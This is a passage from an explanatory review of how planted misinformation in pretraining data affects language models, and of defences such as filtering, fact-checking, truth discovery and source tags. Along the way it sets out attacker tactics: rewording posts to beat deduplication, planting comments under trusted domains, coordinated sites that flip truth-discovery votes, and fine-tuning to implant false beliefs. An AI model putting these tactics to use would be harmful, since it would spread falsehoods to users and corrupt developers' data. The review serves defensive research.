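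The study also examined where in the network the answers changed. These models process a prompt through successive layers (36 in the 3-billion-parameter version), and researchers can estimate which answer ranks highest at each one. When at least half the texts were false, the shift towards falsehoods appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. For the question about the fastest animal, "cheetah" ranked highest in the poisoned model until about layer 26, when the answer switched sharply to "tiger". This suggests that some correct knowledge survived, but the pattern was not typical, because the middle layers showed no clear preference when averaged over all the questions.

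Activation patching copies a model's internal state at one layer into another model while both process the same prompt, to see whether the answer changes. Copying states from an unpoisoned model into a poisoned one restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases. It worked best in layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-parameter model and became less effective as the preference for the falsehood grew stronger. The last layers lead almost directly to the output, so copying their states comes close to copying the unpoisoned model's answer, and success there is only modest evidence that those layers store the falsehood. Patching is also not much of a repair, because a developer who still has the unpoisoned model can use that instead.

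### Learning which authors to trust

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2024), Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed that language models learn to represent types of author, some truthful and some not. If so, a model could handle contradictory claims without averaging them. It could learn that a certain kind of writer repeats the arson story and is wrong about other things too, then ignore the story when it answers as a reliable writer would. The proposal assumed that true and false statements tend to be worded differently, for example in the formal prose of an encyclopedia and the casual tone of social media.

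Ravfogel and colleagues later showed that a model can learn to distinguish true statements from false ones without stylistic cues. In their toy setting, each example contained two facts, either both correct or both random, and the model learned in two stages. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training batches, but for a while it remained almost certain of the correct answer for the second fact even when the first was false. Its internal states began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and it then became less confident after a false statement. Small models trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same stages.

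The separation appeared even when only one example in a thousand was false. But when every example was true, models with all parameters trainable never learned it. A model may therefore need to train on some falsehoods to learn to tell them from truths, which is an argument against trying to remove every falsehood from a corpus.

Learning this way can also make a model's answers worse. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 8B two statements, followed by an unfinished sentence about which language someone speaks. The probability of the correct completion was about 4.5 times lower when the two statements were false than when they were true. The model had presumably learned that false statements tend to appear together, and continued the text accordingly. Shifting its internal state in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones tended to make the correct completion more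 likely again.

What happens inside a model that takes on a whole character is less clear. A model asked to play Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) investigates whether such role-play changes only the output or also what the model internally represents as true. The difference would affect whether a developer could correct a false answer learned from planted misinformation simply by asking the model to respond as a more reliable author.

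An obvious way for an adversary to get around this kind of learning is to put the falsehood among accurate statements. A comment planted on an ordinary web page, as in the experiments of Graf and colleagues, already has innocent text around it. Source tags are meant to give the model a more reliable clue about who produced a document.

### What scale and more true text can do

Adding true text works well against scattered errors. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models assigned 36.1 percent of the probability to the correct solution even when the training data contained four solutions with random errors for every correct one. Frequency matching predicts only 20 percent. The rest of the probability was split among the wrong solutions, so the correct one could still be the most likely single answer.

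When a falsehood is consistent, the outcome depends much more on whether true or false text is more common. A 3.5-million-parameter model favoured the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did. The counting problem does not affect these figures, because each problem had only one wrong solution. The same mechanism should help a developer when most statements about the disputed claim are true.

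True text may also help if it connects a falsehood to something the model can check. Krestnikov extended the false solutions with steps that tied them to checks in other areas of mathematics. The correct solution then won 71 percent of comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47 percent, and 60 percent in the largest, up from 51 percent. These results come only from one-against-one comparisons, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For news, the equivalent might be an article that explains how police arrived at the figure of 183, which gives a model more to learn from than the correct number alone.

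Scale alone shows little sign of solving the problem. The correct solution's share against a single false rule was still about 50 percent at 3.08 billion parameters, and Churina and colleagues found the highest rate of false answers in their largest model. Today's leading models are much larger than any of these, so the experiments cannot show what happens at that size. But size alone seems unlikely to help when documents are alike except for the disputed claim, because a larger model can only match the frequencies of the competing claims more closely. A larger model may well be better at detecting differences between documents, including signs of an unreliable author, but that helps only where such differences exist.

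In a data void, one false account may be most of what a model trains on about a subject, so neither scale nor the existing true text offers much protection. Writing more true text about the subject would help, but the developer would first have to know that someone was lying about it.

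## Screening documents before training

A developer who suspects that a corpus contains planted text can try to remove that text before training. Most developers already discard the bulk of what they collect, though mainly for reasons unrelated to truth. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a standard open pipeline on a sample of Common Crawl. Checks for English, repetition and similar features left 13 percent of the text, and removing duplicates and filtering by quality score cut that to 2.1 percent.

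### Blocked sources and repeated text

The simplest screen uses only a document's web address. A blocklist marks each whole site as keep or drop, and some lists score sites instead. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses scores for 11,520 news sites, merged from six databases. Sites below 0.33 count as unreliable, those above 0.66 as reliable, and the rest as questionable.

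A blocklist of sites rated unreliable can catch the known sites of the Pravda network, but it misses new sites until somebody rates them and lets through false comments on respectable sites. An allowlist admits only approved sites, so it excludes new ones by default. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built an allowlist of 1,397 Japanese domains, including government bodies, universities, companies, news organisations and sites that Wikipedia's editors had cited more than once. This works for choosing evidence in a fact-checking test, but as a pretraining filter it would discard most of the web, including much of what people write about small places and minor events.

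Reliable news sites are also increasingly opting out of AI crawling. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may not access. Among sites with such a file, 60 percent of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23 percent in September 2023. Only 9.1 percent of misinformation sites did so. Between 40 and 50 percent of the reputable sites disallow Common Crawl's crawler, so a corpus built from its archive may be short of good reporting even before it is filtered.

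Duplicate removal compares documents with one another and keeps one copy of each. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a whole training run, combines two web collections whose makers had removed duplicates in different ways. For one, they used a Bloom filter, a compact record of text that has already appeared. For the other, they used MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. Nobody removed the overlap between the collections, so near-copies of a page can still appear in both.

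Removing duplicates stops a campaign that posts the same words everywhere, but attackers can easily reword their posts, and the filter can even help them. Suppose 50 newspapers print the same agency report about arson charges and 50 posts state a false number, each in different words. The filter keeps one copy of the report and all 50 posts. The probability of the falsehood then rises from 0.5 to 0.98 under the earlier formula, q = n / (n + m).

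### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores each document, and the developer keeps those above a cutoff. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that learned to separate curated text from ordinary web pages. Another scores educational value, and *OPEN-1B* kept the roughly 25 percent of documents that scored at least 3. These classifiers measure how closely a document resembles text that somebody liked, so a false article written in the style of an encyclopedia can also score well. Graf and colleagues found that filters usually keep or discard a planted comment along with the page around it.

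Some developers now select documents for the facts they contain. The Russian company Yandex describes its method in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one of its language models. The company searched for web pages that helped a model answer factual test questions, then checked whether its training corpus contained them. Only 35 percent of the pages were in the final corpus. Filters had removed another 24 percent, and the other 41 percent were never in the raw corpus.

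The team then had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained new classifiers on the labels. Running the best one, which had 8 billion parameters, on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The team therefore first used classifiers that needed less compute to select about 5 percent of the corpus for it to check. This cascade kept about 95 percent of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the compute.

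The model's score on a test of factual questions rose by about 5 percentage points in a long training run that combined all the changes to the corpus. Better collection and filtering, along with rewritten copies of factual pages, contributed much of the gain. Selecting pretraining text for facts therefore helped, but the classifier picks pages that contain useful factual claims without checking whether the claims are true. A well-written false page could pass, and the rewriting step would then give the model the same falsehood in several wordings. Few studies have measured the effect of filtering pretraining text by truth.

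Mohri and colleagues doubt that quality filters help once computing power is plentiful. They trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions. For models of at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. They project that the same would hold for all of Common Crawl at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

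But loss on other web and synthetic text does not measure truth, and Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks like good text. They argue that such text is rare. They had GPT-5 mini sort pages matching questions in astronomy, college biology, medical genetics and world religions. In every subject, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those refuting it by at least 12 to 1. Because the count covers only these subjects, it is weak evidence about the topics a propagandist would choose.

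### Why a good classifier removes mostly clean text

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 planted ones, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the clean documents. That would be an excellent result for fluent text.

| | Planted | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 225 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept | 25 | about 99,000,000 |

Only 225 of the million or so removed documents were planted, or about 0.02 percent. Someone checking the removed documents by hand would read about 4,400 for each planted one. Planted documents are so rare that the 1 percent of other documents removed with them far outnumbers them.

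Losing 1 percent of the clean text is a small price in itself, given how much the ordinary filters discard. It matters more which documents go. News reports and fact-checks about a rumour use the same words as the rumour, so a classifier may flag them far more often than 1 percent of the time. (Filters that remove minority speech raise a similar concern.)

Whether the 25 survivors matter depends on how much true text there is on the subject, so screening helps least in a data void. With 1,000 true documents, screening lowers q from 0.2 to about 0.025, or to 0.05 if the classifier also removes half of the true ones. With only five true documents, q falls from 0.98 to 0.83 even if the classifier keeps all five.

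### Searching for unusual examples

Anomaly detectors don't need examples of poisoned documents. They learn what ordinary text in a dataset looks like and score each item by how far it departs from that. They work better against attacks that use strange trigger phrases than against planted claims in normal prose.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on a fine-tuning set of mathematics questions and answers, with 100 poisoned examples mixed into 5,040 benign ones. They ran each detector on the questions and answers separately and together.

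They report precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that the filter flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector called CVDD, which examined only the answers, had the highest F1, at 0.378. Its precision was 0.369, and its recall was 0.388, so it missed most of the poisoned examples. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text caught nothing. The language model had an F1 of 0.024 and a precision of 0.017, about what picking examples at random would give.

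Furukawa and Oprea also gave the detectors an advantage by setting them to flag 2 percent of the examples, roughly the true share of poison, which a developer would not know. CVDD's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.3 percent of the benign answers. At the same rates, it would catch 97 of the 250 planted documents in the larger example and discard 1.3 million clean ones.

This poison had a different purpose from planted misinformation, so the exact scores may not carry over. Planted misinformation is probably also hard to detect, because both kinds of text look like ordinary material on the subject. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed more generally, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Influence-based detection avoids part of this problem by estimating an example's effect on the model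 instead of judging how it reads.

### Checking the claims

Fact-checking is the only one of these screens that directly tests whether a document's claims are true. A program splits the document into separate claims, looks for evidence on each, and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The developer then needs a rule for deciding what to do with the document based on those labels.

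The evidence a model is given affects its fact-checking accuracy more than the choice of model does. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-step scale. Without outside evidence, standard models had average F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 across the six ratings. Built-in web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

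Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better from memory. The 0.90 also needs care because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the article on the claim being checked was among the top three results 96 percent of the time. The models were mostly looking up an answer that a journalist had already worked out. That is useful against old rumours that keep returning, but the database would have no entry for a falsehood invented last week.

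Fact-checking systems are less dependable when they have to find their own evidence. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared several such systems on four sets of claims. The system that did best on biomedical claims had an F1 of 0.70 on them but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. Replacing the evidence the systems found with evidence chosen by people raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points.

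Planted text can also influence the model that checks it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in seven of eight models, a false answer endorsed by a "verified source" overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct answers. An article that attributes its claims to an official body may therefore pass screening more easily if the model reads it as evidence.

People are more reliable, but they cost too much for a pretraining corpus. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 for each claim their annotators checked. At that price, checking ten claims in each of 100 million documents would cost $7.5 billion. The annotators had an average of about nine pages of possible evidence per claim, but still labelled 29 percent of the claims as lacking enough information.

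That last label is hard to use for screening. Keeping every unresolved claim lets in planted stories about events that few others have covered, but dropping them all removes much honest local reporting. A checker can therefore be accurate on the claims it resolves and still help little with a data void.

Truer training data does not always produce a more truthful model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on data a model had filtered by its own judgement led to more factual answers than fine-tuning on data checked against documents, even though the self-filtered data contained fewer supported claims. One possible explanation is that unfamiliar facts encourage guessing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* cites evidence that intensive fine-tuning on new facts can make models fabricate more often. The filtering result concerns fine-tuning, so it does not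 show that false text is harmless in pretraining.

### Truth discovery

Every method described so far needs a trusted list, database or judge. Truth discovery tries to do without one by estimating the reliability of sources and the truth of claims together. It treats a source as reliable if its claims are true, and a claim as probably true if reliable sources make it. Because each estimate depends on the other, the method starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the estimates stabilize.

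Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, used this approach at Google on 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages. In the basic version, each source has an accuracy A, the probability that an answer it gives is correct. Each question has one true answer and n false ones, and a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the false ones. A source then adds a vote to the answer it states:

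vote = ln[nA / (1 − A)]

The probability of an answer v comes from adding up its votes:

P(v) = exp(total votes for v) / sum of exp(total votes) over all possible answers

Each source's new accuracy is the average probability of the answers it gave, and the next round uses these accuracies to recalculate the votes.

As an example, three sites make two claims about the Australian bushfires. Sites A and B report that police charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, and site C reports 183. Site A also attributes one fire to lightning and C attributes it to arson, while B gives no cause. Every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, the default that Dong and colleagues suggest, and n is 10.

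Each vote then has a weight of ln 40, which multiplies an answer's score by 40. For the number of people charged, 24 scores 40 × 40 = 1,600, 183 scores 40, and nine answers that nobody gave score 1 each. The probability of 24 is therefore 1,600/1,649, or 0.97. Lightning and arson each have a probability of 40/89, or 0.45. Averaging these probabilities gives new accuracies of 0.71 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.24 for C.

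In the second round, A's vote multiplies a score by about 24 and C's by about 3. Lightning rises to 0.67, arson falls to 0.08, and the rest goes to causes that nobody mentioned. B doesn't mention that fire, but its agreement with A on the number of charges settled the dispute over its cause.

Now add site D, which belongs to the same people as C and repeats both of its answers.

| Answer | A, B and C: round 1 | A, B and C: round 2 | With D: round 1 | With D: round 2 |
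|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 183 people charged | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Lightning | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Arson | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

One extra site reverses both conclusions. C and D outvote A on the cause of the fire, and the credibility they gain there breaks the tie over the charges. The calculation counts one claim posted twice as two independent confirmations.

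Better initial accuracies make this harder. Dong and colleagues set them using a database of known facts, which roughly halved the squared error of the estimated probabilities in their main model. If, in the example, C and its partners start at 0.5 while A and B stay at 0.8, two coordinated sites can't change the number of charges within two rounds, but three can. Needing one more site would make little difference to a network that can put up hundreds.

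The method worked fairly well on the web of 2014, before this kind of mass-produced text. Dong and colleagues checked by hand 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because the extracted facts were trivial. All 15 gossip sites they examined fell in the bottom half, although PageRank, Google's link-based measure, placed 14 of them in the top 15 percent.

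The method could score only 5.6 million of 26 million websites, because the rest had too few facts the software could extract reliably. Dong and colleagues also acknowledged that detecting copying among billions of sources was an open problem. An adversary could also exploit the trivial facts by filling a site with correct birth dates from an encyclopedia and adding a few false stories. For pretraining, truth discovery looks more useful for resolving honest disagreements than for stopping a misinformation campaign.

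### Disputed and changing facts

All these screens depend on someone's decision about what counts as false. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) uses the same ratings but warns that they are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A developer who uses them to screen a multilingual corpus judges documents from other countries by one country's arguments about its press.

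Developers who screen documents also have to choose a cutoff for misinformation, since there is no technical answer to whether a "half true" statement belongs in a training set. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) tested seven models as misinformation detectors against PolitiFact's ratings and found that their performance depended heavily on which ratings counted as misinformation.

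The truth of other claims changes with time. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46 percent of their questions could change, for instance when a company or a regulator altered its policy, so they dated every label. For example, they found that ambulances in Japan were free as of 15 February 2026, but a new charge would make that answer out of date. A filter that compares old pages with current facts would delete many that were accurate when written. During an emergency, a filter can also delete an early report because it contradicts the official account, even though the report later proves correct.

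Deleting such documents makes a mistake hard to recover from, because the model never sees them. Down-weighting multiplies a document's contribution to the loss by a number w between 0 and 1, so that the document still has some influence. If n documents state the suspect claim and m state its rival, the simple formula becomes

q = wn / (wn + m)

With a weight of 0.1, 250 planted documents count as 25, so against 1,000 true ones q is 0.024, almost the same as after the classifier that removed 90 percent of them. If the developer instead gives that weight only to the documents the classifier flags, rather than deleting them, the million clean documents flagged by mistake keep a tenth of their influence. However, the planted text then counts as 47.5 documents instead of 25 (the 25 that the classifier missed plus a tenth of the other 225).

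There are other reasons to keep some doubtful text. A model has to be trained on a rumour to recognise it, and the toy experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that it may need some falsehoods to learn to tell them from truths. Down-weighting also lets a developer account for degrees of doubt, for example by setting the weight w to the probability a fact-checker assigns to a claim being true. This seems to suit a disputed medical finding better than simply keeping or dropping it.

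For a story known to be fabricated, deletion is often safer than down-weighting, unless the developer means to include the story with a correction. An attacker can offset a weight of 0.1 by planting ten times as many documents. In a data void, where no document states the truth, m is zero and q stays at 1 for any weight above zero, so down-weighting may slow the model's learning of a falsehood without teaching it the correct claim.

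## Marking where each document came from

A developer needs some idea of whether a document is true before deleting or down-weighting it. Tagging requires less judgement because the developer keeps the document at full weight, puts its web address or publisher in front of it, and leaves the model to learn which sources make false claims.

### What a tag changes in the loss

Ordinary pretraining fits p(text), the probability of a document on its own. Training with tags fits p(text | source), the probability of the document given where it came from. The only change to the loss is that the source joins the material the model predicts from:

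L = −Σ log p(token | source, all the tokens before it)

Take ten documents on the Australian bushfires, eight stating that police charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires and two stating 183. Suppose five come from a news agency that is always right and five from a forum where two posts in five are wrong. The model can now assign different probabilities to the same false sentence under two tags:

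- Source: news agency. Police charged 183 people over deliberately lit fires.
- Source: public forum. Police charged 183 people over deliberately lit fires.

The loss is lowest when "183" has a probability of 0 after the agency's tag and 0.4 after the forum's. The average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.34 because the tag reduces the uncertainty about which number comes next.

But most people ask questions without naming a source. If the model treats the two sources as equally likely, its best prediction is their average:

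p(183) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

For an ordinary question, tags help only if somebody adds a trusted tag to the prompt or if tagging changed how much the model learned from each source during training. Otherwise, the result is the same as with no tags.

### Learning more from one source than another

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found evidence that tags can change what a model learns. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases.

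In the first stage, the model trained on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. Separate questions and answers used only the alias, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. Both tags were random strings, and nothing in the text indicated explicitly which one was reliable.

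In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some marked with each tag. The researchers then asked it questions about these aliases without the tags. It answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them afterwards.

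Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. They expected this growth because the test depends on facts about the people that the model has already learned. They also found the effect in other language models and in an image classifier.

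They are unsure why it happens. The first stage may leave the model in a state where learning a reliably tagged definition also improves its answers to related questions. In support of this, they found that a new definition and the questions about it called for more similar parameter changes when the definition had the reliable tag. The effect also weakened as they averaged each update over more examples, as this explanation predicts, but the model's general accuracy fell too.

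Alternatively, the model may store definitions differently depending on the tag and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. But a simple classifier could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's internal activations, so the model probably does not check the tag when it answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model infers from its training data how reliable each source is.

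An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) is closer to the case of conflicting news reports. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on contradictory descriptions of 60 invented chatbots, attributed to two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

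The model repeated TechNews's version in 92 percent of the test cases when TechNews had been right on three quarters of the first 40. The figure was 98 to 100 percent when TechNews had been right at least nine times in ten, and 60 percent when the outlets had been equally reliable. These results cover only whether the model recalls a description. Early attempts to have it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

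In both experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with other text in the training set, so a model could trust a network of sites that confirm one another's stories as much as a careful newspaper. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think teaching models which sources to trust could be very useful against misinformation, but they warn that widespread conspiracy theories could poison a model by seeming to support one another.

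### Quality markers and junk text

Some developers tag text by quality instead of origin. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of a corpus, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the "good" marker.

In models with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little loss of performance on other tasks. It also worked better than pretraining a model normally and then correcting it by fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues name falsehoods as one reason for their work, but their other two tests concerned personal information and code formatting. The same classifiers would be much less useful against planted misinformation, because a fluent false claim often can't be recognised from its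 wording, as an insult usually can.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that tags can help a model ignore junk. They trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, whose subjects the model encountered 100 times each. The rest came from junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once. Adding the junk made the model store up to 20 times less knowledge from the useful biographies. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced that loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and argue that a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

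But the junk in this experiment was rare rather than false. Memorising a biography that never appears again does not lower the loss on later text, so the model does better by using its capacity for other data. A propaganda campaign repeats its claims, and learning a repeated claim lowers the loss whether or not the claim is true. The tag therefore gives the model no similar reason to ignore propaganda.

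### Web addresses in ordinary pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, January 2025) applied tagging to real web text. In its method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), each document begins with its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90 percent of training, and the loss is computed only on the document's own text. During the cooldown, the last 10 percent, the model trains on documents without addresses.

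The cooldown prepares the model for prompts that have no tag. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 55.7 percent on ten standard tests after ordinary training. Putting addresses on every document without a cooldown lowered the score to 50.3 percent, and adding the cooldown raised it to 56.7 percent. An ordinary model matched that score only after training on 50 percent more text.

On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. This is only weak evidence of resistance to falsehoods. Ordinary training on the larger amount of text brought the score to 37.8 percent, so most of the gain may reflect a generally better model. Churina and colleagues also found that TruthfulQA scores barely changed when they taught models new falsehoods.

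Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why addresses help. The model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or it may organise what it learns better when it knows which documents belong together. Only the first would help much against planted claims. When the researchers replaced each address with a random code, the average score stayed at 56.7 percent, so the model did not need the meaning of the addresses. It could still have learned which codes marked useful sites, so the result fits either explanation.

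In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi got no improvement from MeCo on their data and tests. But when they mixed tagged and untagged documents throughout training, a model given full web addresses as tags needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Tags giving a quality score or a topic did not reduce the number of tokens needed.

A follow-up that November, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), traced the difference to how specific the tags were. The table combines both sets of results.

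| Tag | Tokens needed to match 100 billion without tags |
|---|---|
| Full web address | 60 billion |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | no saving |
| Quality score, in tenths | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, from fixed lists | no saving |
| Topic and format, described freely | 80 billion |

The quality scores measured how educational a page was, so they do not show whether a truth rating would help. Combining the web address with the detailed score gave no lasting benefit. The end of a web address often summarises the page, which makes the text easier to predict whether or not the source is reliable.

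Training with addresses also helped more when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 percent on nine tests, against 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues had found a much larger effect of prompt length in April 2025, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained small models on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules, and the tags revealed none, one, three or all five of these. They hid the tags on half the training strings and used no tags in the test prompts. They then measured how often a model could finish a string grammatically.

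Given the first five symbols, the model trained without tags succeeded 81 percent of the time. The model whose tags revealed three choices succeeded 7 percent of the time, and the one whose tags revealed all five never did. Given 25 symbols, they succeeded 82, 88 and 83 percent of the time, respectively. The models trained with detailed tags had apparently relied on them instead of learning to work out the grammar from a few symbols. Tags lowered the average loss only when the test text had them too.

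This matters for misinformation because people usually ask chatbots short questions without naming a source. A model that was always given the address in training may become worse at recognising an unreliable author from the writing alone. However, artificial grammars are very different from news, and the web-text model trained with addresses did no worse than the ordinary one on short prompts.

### The lack of a direct test

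None of these four 2025 studies planted a false claim. They measured how quickly models learn and how accurately they complete tests or strings, and a model could improve on both and still repeat a false claim. Commercial interest has also focused on efficiency. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes tagging each document with its type, language, domain and source, and says the purpose is to make training faster and more efficient. *The SMeL Test* (August 2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, still listed tagged pretraining as a direction for future research.

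The closest experiment comes from research on deliberately implanting false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Each generated document began with the same short marker. Together, the marker and the web text kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. But the model still gave the false temperature when asked about baking, and used it when writing code for an oven.

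So a tag can fail to stop a falsehood from spreading to the questions where it matters. But this was a hard case, because the marker had no meaning the model could have learned beforehand, and nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the marked documents. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, by contrast, the model could learn from the questions and answers which tag to discount.

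Slocum and colleagues also varied whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. This made no difference to how strongly the model adopted the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday wording did weaken the belief on some measures, but it changed more of the text, so the cause is unclear. The sources were named in the text rather than in a tag, and all the documents agreed with one another, so the result does not rule out an effect when reliable and unreliable sources disagree.

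A better test would put true and false claims under different addresses and compare models trained with and without the tags. *MAPLE* (2026), which studies question answering for particular regions, has a suitable design. It pretrains matching models on the same news articles with and without the address, country and continent, then tests them with and without those tags in the prompt. Adding planted claims to such an experiment would show whether tags make models less likely to treat them as true, and whether any benefit remains when the user names no source.

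### False text under a trusted address

A tag for a whole page also covers the comments below the article, which Graf and colleagues identified as a way into pretraining data. A false claim planted in the comments under a respected newspaper's report therefore gets the newspaper's tag. In the earlier formula, q = n / (n + m), the counts for a tagged answer include only documents with that tag. If the planted comment is the only text on the newspaper's site about a minor incident, q is 1 even under the trusted tag.

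The tag could also help the attacker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with tags that only imperfectly indicated whether a definition was correct. When the reliable tag was correct for 95 percent of aliases, the model learned the wrong definitions under that tag better than the correct definitions under the unreliable one. Similarly, a model might learn a false comment better if it carries the tag of a newspaper with a good record.

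A developer could tag comments separately from the articles above them. Korbak and colleagues showed that models can learn from markers placed before individual sentences, so a tag doesn't have to cover a whole page. But the program that extracts text from web pages would have to record where the article ends and the comments begin.

Copied text causes a different problem, because the address identifies who republished a claim, not who invented it. The Glassbridge sites that republish Chinese state media, for example, would have separate tags, and their agreement could make each look more reliable.

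Repetition has a similar effect when sources appear in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference. The experiment did not involve training, so it only suggests what might happen when a tagged corpus contains many copies of a claim.

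Forging a tag inside a document should be easier to prevent, because the crawler already knows which address it visited and a developer can enclose the real tag in special tokens that text from web pages can't produce. An address that merely looks trustworthy is harder to deal with. Gao and colleagues found that invented addresses could steer their model, and that adding one suggesting a fact quiz improved its answers to general knowledge questions. A propagandist who registers a respectable-sounding name might therefore benefit before the site has any track record. Replacing addresses with random codes would prevent this without apparently reducing general performance, but the model could then no longer use genuine clues such as a government domain.

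### Sources with no record

Most websites contribute too little text for a model to learn much about their reliability. In the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, the most common 2 percent of sites supplied 65 percent of the text, and each of the others supplied roughly 100 documents or fewer. Labelling all the less common sites "unknown" reduced the benefit of tagging, so the model was evidently learning something from small sites. But a new site has no past articles to compare with other sources.

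A model may not be suspicious of a source it has never seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included some second-stage definitions under a tag that was new to the model. When they asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these than on definitions under the tag that had always been reliable. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two training stages. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a model to discount a newly created propaganda site.

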